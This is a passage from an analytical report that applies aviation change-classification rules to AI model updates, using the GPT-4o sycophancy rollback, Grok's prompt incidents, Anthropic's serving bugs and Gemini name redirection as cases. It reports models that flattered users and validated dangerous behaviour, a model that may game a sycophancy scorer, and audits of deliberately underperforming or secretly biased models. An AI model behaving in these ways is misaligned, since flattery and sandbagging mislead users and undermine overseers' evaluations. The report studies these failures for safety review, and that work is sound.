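In one example, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time it took. At the chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. From samples like this, the researchers could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Measuring such rates by counting failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

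This greatly reduces the resources needed to study rare failures. The method requires access to both models, which a developer has. But the tests used models far smaller than frontier models, and researchers must specify the failure and have a reliable way to recognise it.

### Behaviours that no one listed

All these calculations start with a score, so, like a safety case, they cover only what someone thought to include. If the score counts correct tax deadlines, testing more prompts makes the developer more certain about the deadlines but doesn't measure whether the model has started flattering users. Zhang, Wu and Qian therefore exclude undiscovered groups of questions from their guarantee. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had no launch evaluation that specifically tracked flattery.

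Breaking down an existing benchmark score can reveal some changes that the average hides. *TIDE* (2026) divides benchmark questions into narrower capabilities and compares models on each. Its comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on one benchmark showed that an update can improve some capabilities while degrading others. The developer doesn't have to name the capabilities in advance, but the method can find regressions only in what the benchmark already measures.

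### Searching for unlisted differences

Other tools compare two versions of a model without starting from a score. They look for any systematic difference, which a developer can then judge. This is the best way to address unlisted behaviours, because it reveals some of them before release, so developers can list them.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into general claims, for example that one version uses more tables. The researchers then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

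Researchers compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025 and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Their method needs only API access, so outsiders can use it too.

The researchers also tested models with planted changes. They found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice, although this showed up in only 3.4 per cent of comparisons. But they missed that another model had been trained to assume its users were female. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed this assumption, and the model never stated it in its answers.

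Besides reading a model's answers, a developer can examine the probabilities it assigns to words it doesn't choose. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the model before and after fine-tuning over ordinary web text and records which possible next words have become more likely. Words that appear often in this list suggest what the model has learned. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text.

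In a model with planted biases, this method found words related to more than a third of them without being told what to look for. It missed the rest, but the task is hard. In an earlier exercise with 52 hidden biases, some teams of human auditors failed after tens of hours of work. In another, auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one correctly.

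Comparing the activity inside the two networks can provide further clues. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that researchers can identify the subject of narrow training from the traces it leaves. Real updates may be harder to analyse because they usually combine many kinds of data. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training, Minder and colleagues' method became less effective. Diff Mining did better than that method at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

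*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison of internal activity to models with different structures, which would matter for a weight swap to an entirely different model. It presents the method as a way to find "unknown unknowns" that researchers must then confirm by other means.

Rare behaviours may not show up in any of these comparisons, so Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates what an update has changed. At each word it computes

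amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score),

and the model chooses its next word from the amplified scores. If an update raised a word's score from 2.0 to 2.5, setting α = 4 would give 2.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.5. This is the reverse of what Reichherzer and colleagues do, since it pushes the model further in the direction of the update and so makes any bad habit the update introduced more common. According to Kocher and colleagues, the amount of amplification needs careful tuning, because too much makes the text incoherent before some hidden behaviours appear.

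Comparing answers to 1,000 prompts takes much less work than a full safety evaluation, so a developer could do it before classifying an update. An unexpected difference would be a reason to class the update as major, and the developer could add the behaviour to its list and test it against a margin from then on. Finding no difference would be much weaker evidence that the update is minor because, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge, their evaluation can't measure how many real differences the search missed.

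## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that most ChatGPT users were using, then withdrew the replacement within days because it flattered them. OpenAI's two public accounts describe the training, review and launch decision in enough detail to classify the update under aviation's criteria for major and minor changes.

The regression was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honesty. Some of it was merely silly, as when the chatbot told a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations about hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have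 an eating disorder asked for them.

### Rollout, patch and rollback

OpenAI gives this timeline:

- On Thursday 24 April it began the rollout, and on Friday it finished.
- Over the next two days it monitored early usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

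ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts. Companies that used the model through the API did not receive the update.

OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle update" and did not proactively announce it. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The entry gave users no reason to expect more praise, and OpenAI later conceded that its notes had too little information.

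### How changes that looked good singly failed together

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

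As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal rates a frank answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 points with one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three it trails by 0.2, so training now favours the flattering answer. Tests of each change alone and of each pair would have found the frank answer ahead. A developer would have anticipated the reversal only if it had recorded the size of the lead as well as which answer scored higher.

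In this example the effects add up, but real changes can also strengthen each other. For instance, a model that has stored a user's opinions has more to agree with. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

How much each change contributed is uncertain. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It puts most of the blame on the weight given to exchanges that users liked, which it reports OpenAI's teams found to be too high. OpenAI's first account also blamed short-term feedback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, which would have shown how much each one contributed.

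Aviation guidance covers this kind of problem. EASA tells people who classify changes to watch for interactions between disciplines, such as systems and structures. It lets a company merge several approved flight manuals as a minor change, but only if the manuals are compatible. OpenAI's evidence that each of its changes was good did not show that the changes were compatible.

However, OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but its tests didn't measure sycophancy. Three changes can be combined in seven ways, counting each change alone, and the combination OpenAI tested was the only one users received.

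### What each layer of review showed

| Review | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
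| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought its behaviour was slightly off |

An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of everyone else. It was a poor check on this update because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested these on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and returned to it most often. User approval therefore shaped the training and then decided which trained model to release, so a flattering model would do well at both stages.

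The expert testers were the only reviewers who noticed a problem, and accounts differ on what they noticed. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too quick to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before it released the update.

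The company launched the update anyway because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considered the company's decision to follow metrics over its testers the biggest mistake of the episode.

Researchers had known about sycophancy for years. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and by Sharma and colleagues, who studied the behaviour in five AI assistants. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

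### Classifying the update twice

The table shows how EASA's seven conditions apply to what OpenAI knew before release and to what emerged later. The Model Spec serves as the certification basis because it was the closest thing OpenAI had to a list of behavioural requirements.

| Condition | Before release | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Requirements need adjusting | No: the Model Spec already covered sycophancy | Arguable: OpenAI later added guidance on delusions and emotional reliance |
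| (b) New interpretation of a requirement | No sign of one | Arguable: OpenAI treated approval as evidence of helpfulness |
| (c) Method not accepted for this kind of change | Arguable: the A/B tests measured what training rewarded | Yes |
| (d) Considerable new evidence | Yes: retrained weights | Yes |
| (e) Altered limits | No | No |
| (f) Mandatory safety fix | No | No |
| (g) Hazardous or catastrophic failure | Depends on which failures are listed | Yes: the model validated dangerous behaviour |

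The update is major both times, and before release, condition (d) is enough to make it so. The software rule gives the same result because OpenAI had changed the weights. The basic definition does too, because the release notes advertised improvements and aviation counts an improvement as an effect. None of these results requires sycophancy to be on a list of graded failures. The software rule does require some serious failure that the model could contribute to, but a dangerous answer about suicide or health qualifies, and OpenAI already tested for those.

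But the same reasoning would have made all five of OpenAI's major GPT-4o updates major changes under aviation's criteria, so the label would not have distinguished the April update from the others. Running the existing tests more thoroughly, with more mathematics problems and a larger A/B test, would not have helped either, because it would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

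The procedure for a major change might have helped more than the classification itself. If OpenAI had needed to propose a way of showing compliance with each part of the Model Spec, as an aircraft company does for its certification basis, it would have had none to propose for sycophancy. But there would have been many other gaps, because the expanded Model Spec was 63 pages long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, and much of it is hard to test. The exercise would have stopped the launch only if OpenAI or a regulator had treated such gaps as a reason to wait.

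Condition (c) comes closest to describing what was unusual about this update. A/B testing was an established method at OpenAI, but EASA asks whether a method has been accepted "as appropriate for the nature of the change". A reviewer who understood how the training and the test were related could have seen in advance, without a list of harms, that a test of user approval was not an independent check on a model trained to win user approval. The reviewer would have had to apply the condition strictly, because OpenAI could have answered that it had used the same tests for earlier updates.

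Condition (g) depends much more on the list. If the list omits sycophancy, a warmer manner looks like a change of style and would probably be graded minor. Adding sycophancy to the list wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the grade depends on what the model praises. The failure is minor if it praises a cereal cafe but hazardous if it praises a user for starving themselves.

The developer would also have to choose a test for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the research and found that the term had no systematic definition and that studies used different conceptions of it, which made their results hard to compare. A test of whether a model repeats a user's preferred answer, like the one Perez and colleagues used, could easily miss a model that overpraises business plans.

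Conditions (e) and (f) did not apply, but (e) is relevant to a change in how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote afterwards that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less often a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. In Canadian military aviation, a new role can count as a design change, but ChatGPT's users had given it this new role themselves, so there was no update to classify for that change.

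### Whether the interface rule would have caught it

Under EASA's interface rule, a change can be major simply because it alters the pilots' displays. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is the wording of its answers, and OpenAI's release notes described changes to that wording. On this reading, the rule would have classified the update as major using only what OpenAI knew at the time, however subtle the company expected the change to be.

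It makes sense to apply the rule to tone because many users judge a plan partly by how warmly the chatbot responds to it, much as pilots act on what their displays show. Tone may also be hard to separate from accuracy. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

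The rule would also catch many harmless updates. According to OpenAI's release notes, an update in January 2025 made GPT-4o more enthusiastic about emojis, and updates in 2026 made answers more measured in February, cut down on teaser phrases in March and made answers easier to read in May. A developer could limit the rule to changes in how a model expresses approval, confidence or disagreement. That would be far more practical, but only someone who already had sycophancy in mind would write such a rule.

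### Classifying the patch and the rollback

The emergency edit to the system prompt was short. Willison compared the two versions, which an outsider had extracted from the chatbot. In the old version, OpenAI instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and in the new one, it instructed the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee first blamed the original system message, but the company later confirmed that the phrase about vibes was not the cause and that the edit was a temporary workaround.

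Condition (f), on mandatory fixes, doesn't strictly apply to this edit, because no regulator had ordered OpenAI to do anything. If OpenAI's own decision to correct the fault counted as an order, both the patch and the rollback would be mandatory fixes, and therefore major changes. The rollback would be the final remedy.

EASA's leeway on simple mandatory fixes doesn't cover the patch, a few sentences of prompt text, because that leeway depends on the regulator's involvement and nobody outside OpenAI was involved. Condition (d) also applies, since the company had little time to gather evidence about the new wording and at least one employee had misdiagnosed the fault. The patch therefore seems to be a major change. It would still have been wrong to delay it for a full review while the faulty version was answering users, so a rule for models would need to let a developer release an urgent fix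 first and supply the evidence afterwards.

Strictly speaking, the rollback was a major change until somebody had tested the restored model with its adjusted system prompt. Restoring a complete earlier system is minor, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service. The restored weights were therefore running with different instructions.

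The restored version was also a flawed baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A later update with no appreciable effect compared with GG would have been minor, even though it would have kept GG's sycophancy.

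Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in service for less than a week and the cases span a much longer period, so they don't measure the harm HH did. They are better evidence that the baseline model restored after HH was not safe.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

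In its second account, OpenAI made several commitments:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
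- It would announce updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and explain their known limitations.

The first commitment in effect changes the list of characteristics that matter. The last drops the idea that some updates are too small to mention, as OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

The company has visibly kept some of these promises. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to change the length of answers. Reviewers had again missed a side effect before release, but this time OpenAI's own automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

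OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. In January 2026, it announced a change to GPT-5.2's personality prompt that it might once have made silently. But several later entries in the release notes, such as those for GPT-5.3 Instant in March, list improvements but no limitations.

In August 2026, a release decision tested OpenAI's commitment on blocking launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on new default models for ChatGPT, describes simulated conversations with users at risk of self-harm. The share of the model's messages that violated policy tripled, from 3.3 per cent for the previous default to 9.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (reported as compliance scores of 0.967 and 0.901). OpenAI called the regression statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments.

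As in April 2025, results from real users outweighed a warning from another part of the review. However, the online experiments of 2026 tested for the harmful behaviour itself, while those of 2025 measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI also published the bad result. The percentages do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult. Still, a limited online experiment can easily miss a rise in something as rare as harmful answers about self-harm.

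### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025, based on each model's answers to a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast version were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. OpenAI achieved this by retraining, and noted that system prompts have a "more limited impact" on a model's answers. The April 2025 patch to the system prompt was therefore a weaker remedy than the rollback.

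OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. A good score afterwards is less convincing because the model may have learned to satisfy the scorer. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement but warns that this kind of training could eventually teach models to flatter in ways users do not notice. The results from real users are somewhat better evidence than the fixed test, but OpenAI would still have had to decide which answers counted as sycophantic.

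In October 2025, OpenAI updated how GPT-5 handles distress after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. It also introduces a new evaluation of emotional reliance.

Researchers have built tests for other forms of sycophancy. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing, and *SPINE* (2026) also examines pressure over many turns. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of users' desired self-image. Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical, so the problem is not confined to the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

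OpenAI's recent safety reports give sycophancy less prominence. The August 2026 report covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm but has no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main safety points, none about sycophancy. OpenAI may well still test for it before each launch, but outsiders cannot track the score from one model to the next.

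### The end of GPT-4o

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the old model from the menu. Many users objected, some of whom were deeply attached to it, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that GPT-5, the safer model, was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users, the measure that had favoured HH, by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

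OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, but more than 20,000 people had signed petitions about its removal. Futurism reported that the model was also central to nearly a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI. The company kept it available through the API, so other businesses could still build products with it.

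## Other unannounced changes: prompts, serving software and redirected model names

The GPT-4o regression of April 2025 came from an update that OpenAI had planned, tested and chosen to release. Other regressions can start when someone edits a prompt without permission or an engineer misconfigures some servers. To users, these look much like a planned update gone bad, because the answers get worse without explanation. Aviation's major and minor classes apply only to planned changes, so a developer first has to work out what kind of fault it has.

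### Three kinds of fault

The phrase "unannounced regression" can refer to any of these:

- an intended change that the developer wrongly judged to be small
- an unauthorised change, which someone made without going through the approval process
- a production defect, where the system that answers users differs from the one the developer designed

Aviation's classification rules cover only intended changes. If a mechanic fits an unapproved part or a factory drills a hole in the wrong place, the approved type design stays the same, but that aircraft does not conform to it. Manufacturers handle such problems through the quality system their production approval requires, which includes inspecting parts and keeping faulty ones off the aircraft. Correcting the hole makes the aircraft match the approved design, so it is not a design change. But if the drawing put the hole in the wrong place, correcting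 the drawing is a design change, and the company has to classify it.

A deployed model would conform if its weights, prompt, settings and serving software matched the recorded baseline. This is often easier to check than behaviour, because comparing two files gives a definite answer.

### xAI's prompts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about business software. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and bypassed its review process for prompt changes,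 but did not name the person or publish the wording.

If the employee had submitted this edit for review, it would have been a major change, because it added a behavioural instruction that no existing evidence covered. But a stricter classification rule has no effect on someone who bypasses review. This was a conformity problem, and the useful remedies are to restrict who can edit the prompt and to check automatically that the live prompt matches the approved one. xAI promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts.

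Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes an earlier incident in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that incident on an employee's unapproved prompt change too. In aviation, two similar lapses in three months would raise doubts about the company's quality system, even if its design was sound.

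The July incident is harder to classify. Late on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the chatbot, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the new code had unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions. The company ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a prompt to see what each one does, and traced the behaviour to a few lines. In them, xAI had instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

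On this account, xAI intended to change the code but not the instructions. If Grok counted as Level B software, EASA's software rule would classify any change to the code that assembles the prompt as major, however small it looked. The checks xAI added in May covered employees' edits to the prompt, and reviewing those edits would not necessarily reveal that other code had altered the same text. A simple safeguard would be to compare the complete text that reaches the model before and after every code change, which would have revealed the old lines immediately, without any evaluation of Grok's behaviour.

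A reviewer who saw the lines might still have approved some of them, because an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging looks like a matter of style. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", which is a good reason not to judge a prompt edit just by reading it.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and attributed the episode to Musk's efforts to build his political views into the model. After the fix, xAI's prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as empirical evidence supported them. If The Decoder is right, xAI had intended part of what it described as a defect. Any developer has some incentive to describe a failure as a defect, because a defect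 only needs repairing, while an intended change also raises the question of who approved it and why.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic found three bugs, none of which involved a change to the weights. The table is based on InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), except for the dates of the routing error, which come from Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

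| Bug | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors as the model generated text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler bug | The software that picks each next word did not compile correctly for TPUs | Haiku 3.5, almost two weeks |

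Anthropic's incident log described the routing error as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's fuller account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), puts the share at 0.8 per cent, rising to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users were affected. A low error rate per request can affect many users because each sends many requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 50 would have a 1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33 per cent chance of having at least one misrouted.

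The routing error and the wrong server setting are production defects, so correcting them would not be a design change. Anthropic requires its installations on different hardware to be equivalent, and moving a request between equivalent installations would be a minor change. The affected servers did not meet this requirement, so their users did not get the intended system.

The compiler bug is harder to classify. A compiler translates source code into executable code, so at Level B a faulty build would be a major change even if the programmers had not changed the source. The company would have to verify the compiled code as well as the source.

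Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, criticised Anthropic for an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of software. Anthropic had promised to run more sensitive evaluations of answer quality in more places. Hearn's criticism is convincing for the bug in the routine meant to find the most probable next words, because a unit test can check that exactly. In an evaluation of the whole model, the same fault appears only as a slightly lower score, which is easy to mistake for noise. Anthropic admitted that it missed the problems for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

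Users can rarely tell at the time what kind of fault they are seeing. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) for three of its API services. The first notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could mean slow responses, failed responses or worse answers.

### Two decisions and a bug in Claude Code

Anthropic blamed three changes for the decline in Claude Code's quality in spring 2026. It had intended two of them, the lower default reasoning effort and the instruction to keep answers short. The third contained a bug.

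Anthropic had announced the lower default in a message inside the product. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but it underestimated how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. After complaints, it added start-up notices showing how to change the setting, but most users kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April, about five weeks after making it.

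The prompt change took effect on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic instructed the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions, so a reviewer could reasonably have classed the edit as minor. After complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

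In this case a major classification would probably have helped, provided it had triggered the broader evaluations before release. In OpenAI's GPT-4o case, more of the same tests would have missed the problem. But a drop this small is hard to detect. Suppose it meant that the success rate on a set of programming tasks fell from 80 to 77 per cent. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop, the standard formula gives

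n = 6.18 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,300

tasks for each version, so a test of a few hundred would often miss the drop.

The bug came from a change Anthropic made on 26 March to save money and time. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning during a session, and the change was meant to clear old reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made earlier choices. The faulty code passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic hid the symptoms, and finding the cause took more than a week. When the company later had its models review the code with the relevant context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

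The bug was a production defect if the baseline records the intended behaviour, because the system in service departed from it. If the baseline records the released code, the bug was part of the design, like a hole drawn in the wrong place on a blueprint. Aviation takes this second view because the regulator approves the software itself. The company would have had to show before approval that the new code met its requirements, and fixing the bug would have been another design change.

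By the time Anthropic explained this on 23 April, some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that several felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. The three changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

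### When a model name leads to different weights

Companies that build products on a model choose it by name. A pinned name, which often includes a date, is supposed to identify one fixed version, and customers usually choose one to avoid updates. An alias, such as Google's "gemini-flash-latest", refers to whichever version the developer currently recommends, so customers who choose one have agreed to receive updates.

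Complaints that models change while their names stay the same go back at least to 2023. That year, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent between its March and June versions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime, so the model might have switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", without losing any ability.

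Google's release notes for its Gemini API record several cases in which requests for one model went to another:

| Requested model | Model that answered | Start of redirection | Earlier entry in the release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 6 May 2025 | None |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | gemini-2.5-pro | 26 June 2025 | 21 days before |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 9 March 2026 | 11 days before, announcing a shutdown |
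| gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | 8 October 2026 | None |
| gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-3.6-flash | 8 October 2026 | None |

The first redirection caused the most anger because the name contained a date. 9to5Google reported that Google described the new version as improved and told customers that "no action is required". On Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one company wrote that its internal evaluations now failed in many cases. Another user's tool for comparing legal texts no longer worked properly. One user thought the new version followed instructions better but still praised the March version for its honest criticism, and another disagreed that the new version followed instructions better.

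Forum users also found that Vertex AI, Google's other service for the same models, still provided the March version under the old name. Customers using the same name therefore got different weights depending on which service they used.

By aviation's criteria this is a major change, because it replaced the weights with those of a different model, even if Google believed the new model was better. Google later acknowledged that the new model was worse in some ways. Its employee Logan Kilpatrick wrote that the June version closed the gap on "03-25 regressions", according to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

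The redirections of October 2026 affected models Google had declared generally available, so it could not defend them by saying the models were unfinished, as it reasonably could have for a preview. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash, for use in coding and agents, eight weeks before the redirections. Some customers may have had notice by email or on Google's separate deprecations page.

Instead of redirecting a model name, a developer can let requests fail, as Google did with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026 after more than three months' notice. The customer's product then stops working until its owner chooses and tests a replacement, whereas redirection keeps it running on a model the owner may never have tested. Redirection is probably better for a recipe app, but for a tool that checks medication doses, an obvious failure could be much safer than an unexplained change. Developers could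 let customers choose between the two for each product.

Developers make fairly limited promises about model names. In their 2025 documentation, Anthropic stated that dated versions of its models do not change, and OpenAI recommended dated versions for consistent behaviour. According to ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, Google promised in its documentation to give at least two weeks' notice before shutting down a preview, but gave only 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro.

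Even if Google, Anthropic or OpenAI keeps its promise in full, that promise covers only part of the system. A pinned name fixes the weights, but the developer can still change the serving software. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 affected API customers as well as app users, and pinning a version would not have protected them.

### Approval and notice

Approving a change and telling users about it are separate duties. An update may be safe, well tested and better on average, and still mislead people who had learned how the old version behaved. Hatherley, in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), calls this problem update opacity. It arises when an expert user cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

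People may not notice that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied people who used a facial recognition system to identify people in historical photographs. In an online experiment and a diary study, participants found updates to the underlying model hard to notice, even though these affected how they worked and how well they performed. Participants also developed conflicting theories about what was happening.

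*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to help decide whether stroke patients should be treated on site, transferred to a specialist centre or monitored. After eight months the supplier retrains the model because the hospital's scanners have new software. Average performance improves slightly, and the supplier is not required to seek a new approval. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and doctors who have learned when to trust it do not know about the change.

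Announcing every update would not solve the problem, because doctors would soon stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose a threshold. The supplier records a set of measurements m when it deploys the system, at time t₀, and repeats them after each update, at time tᵢ. It informs users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

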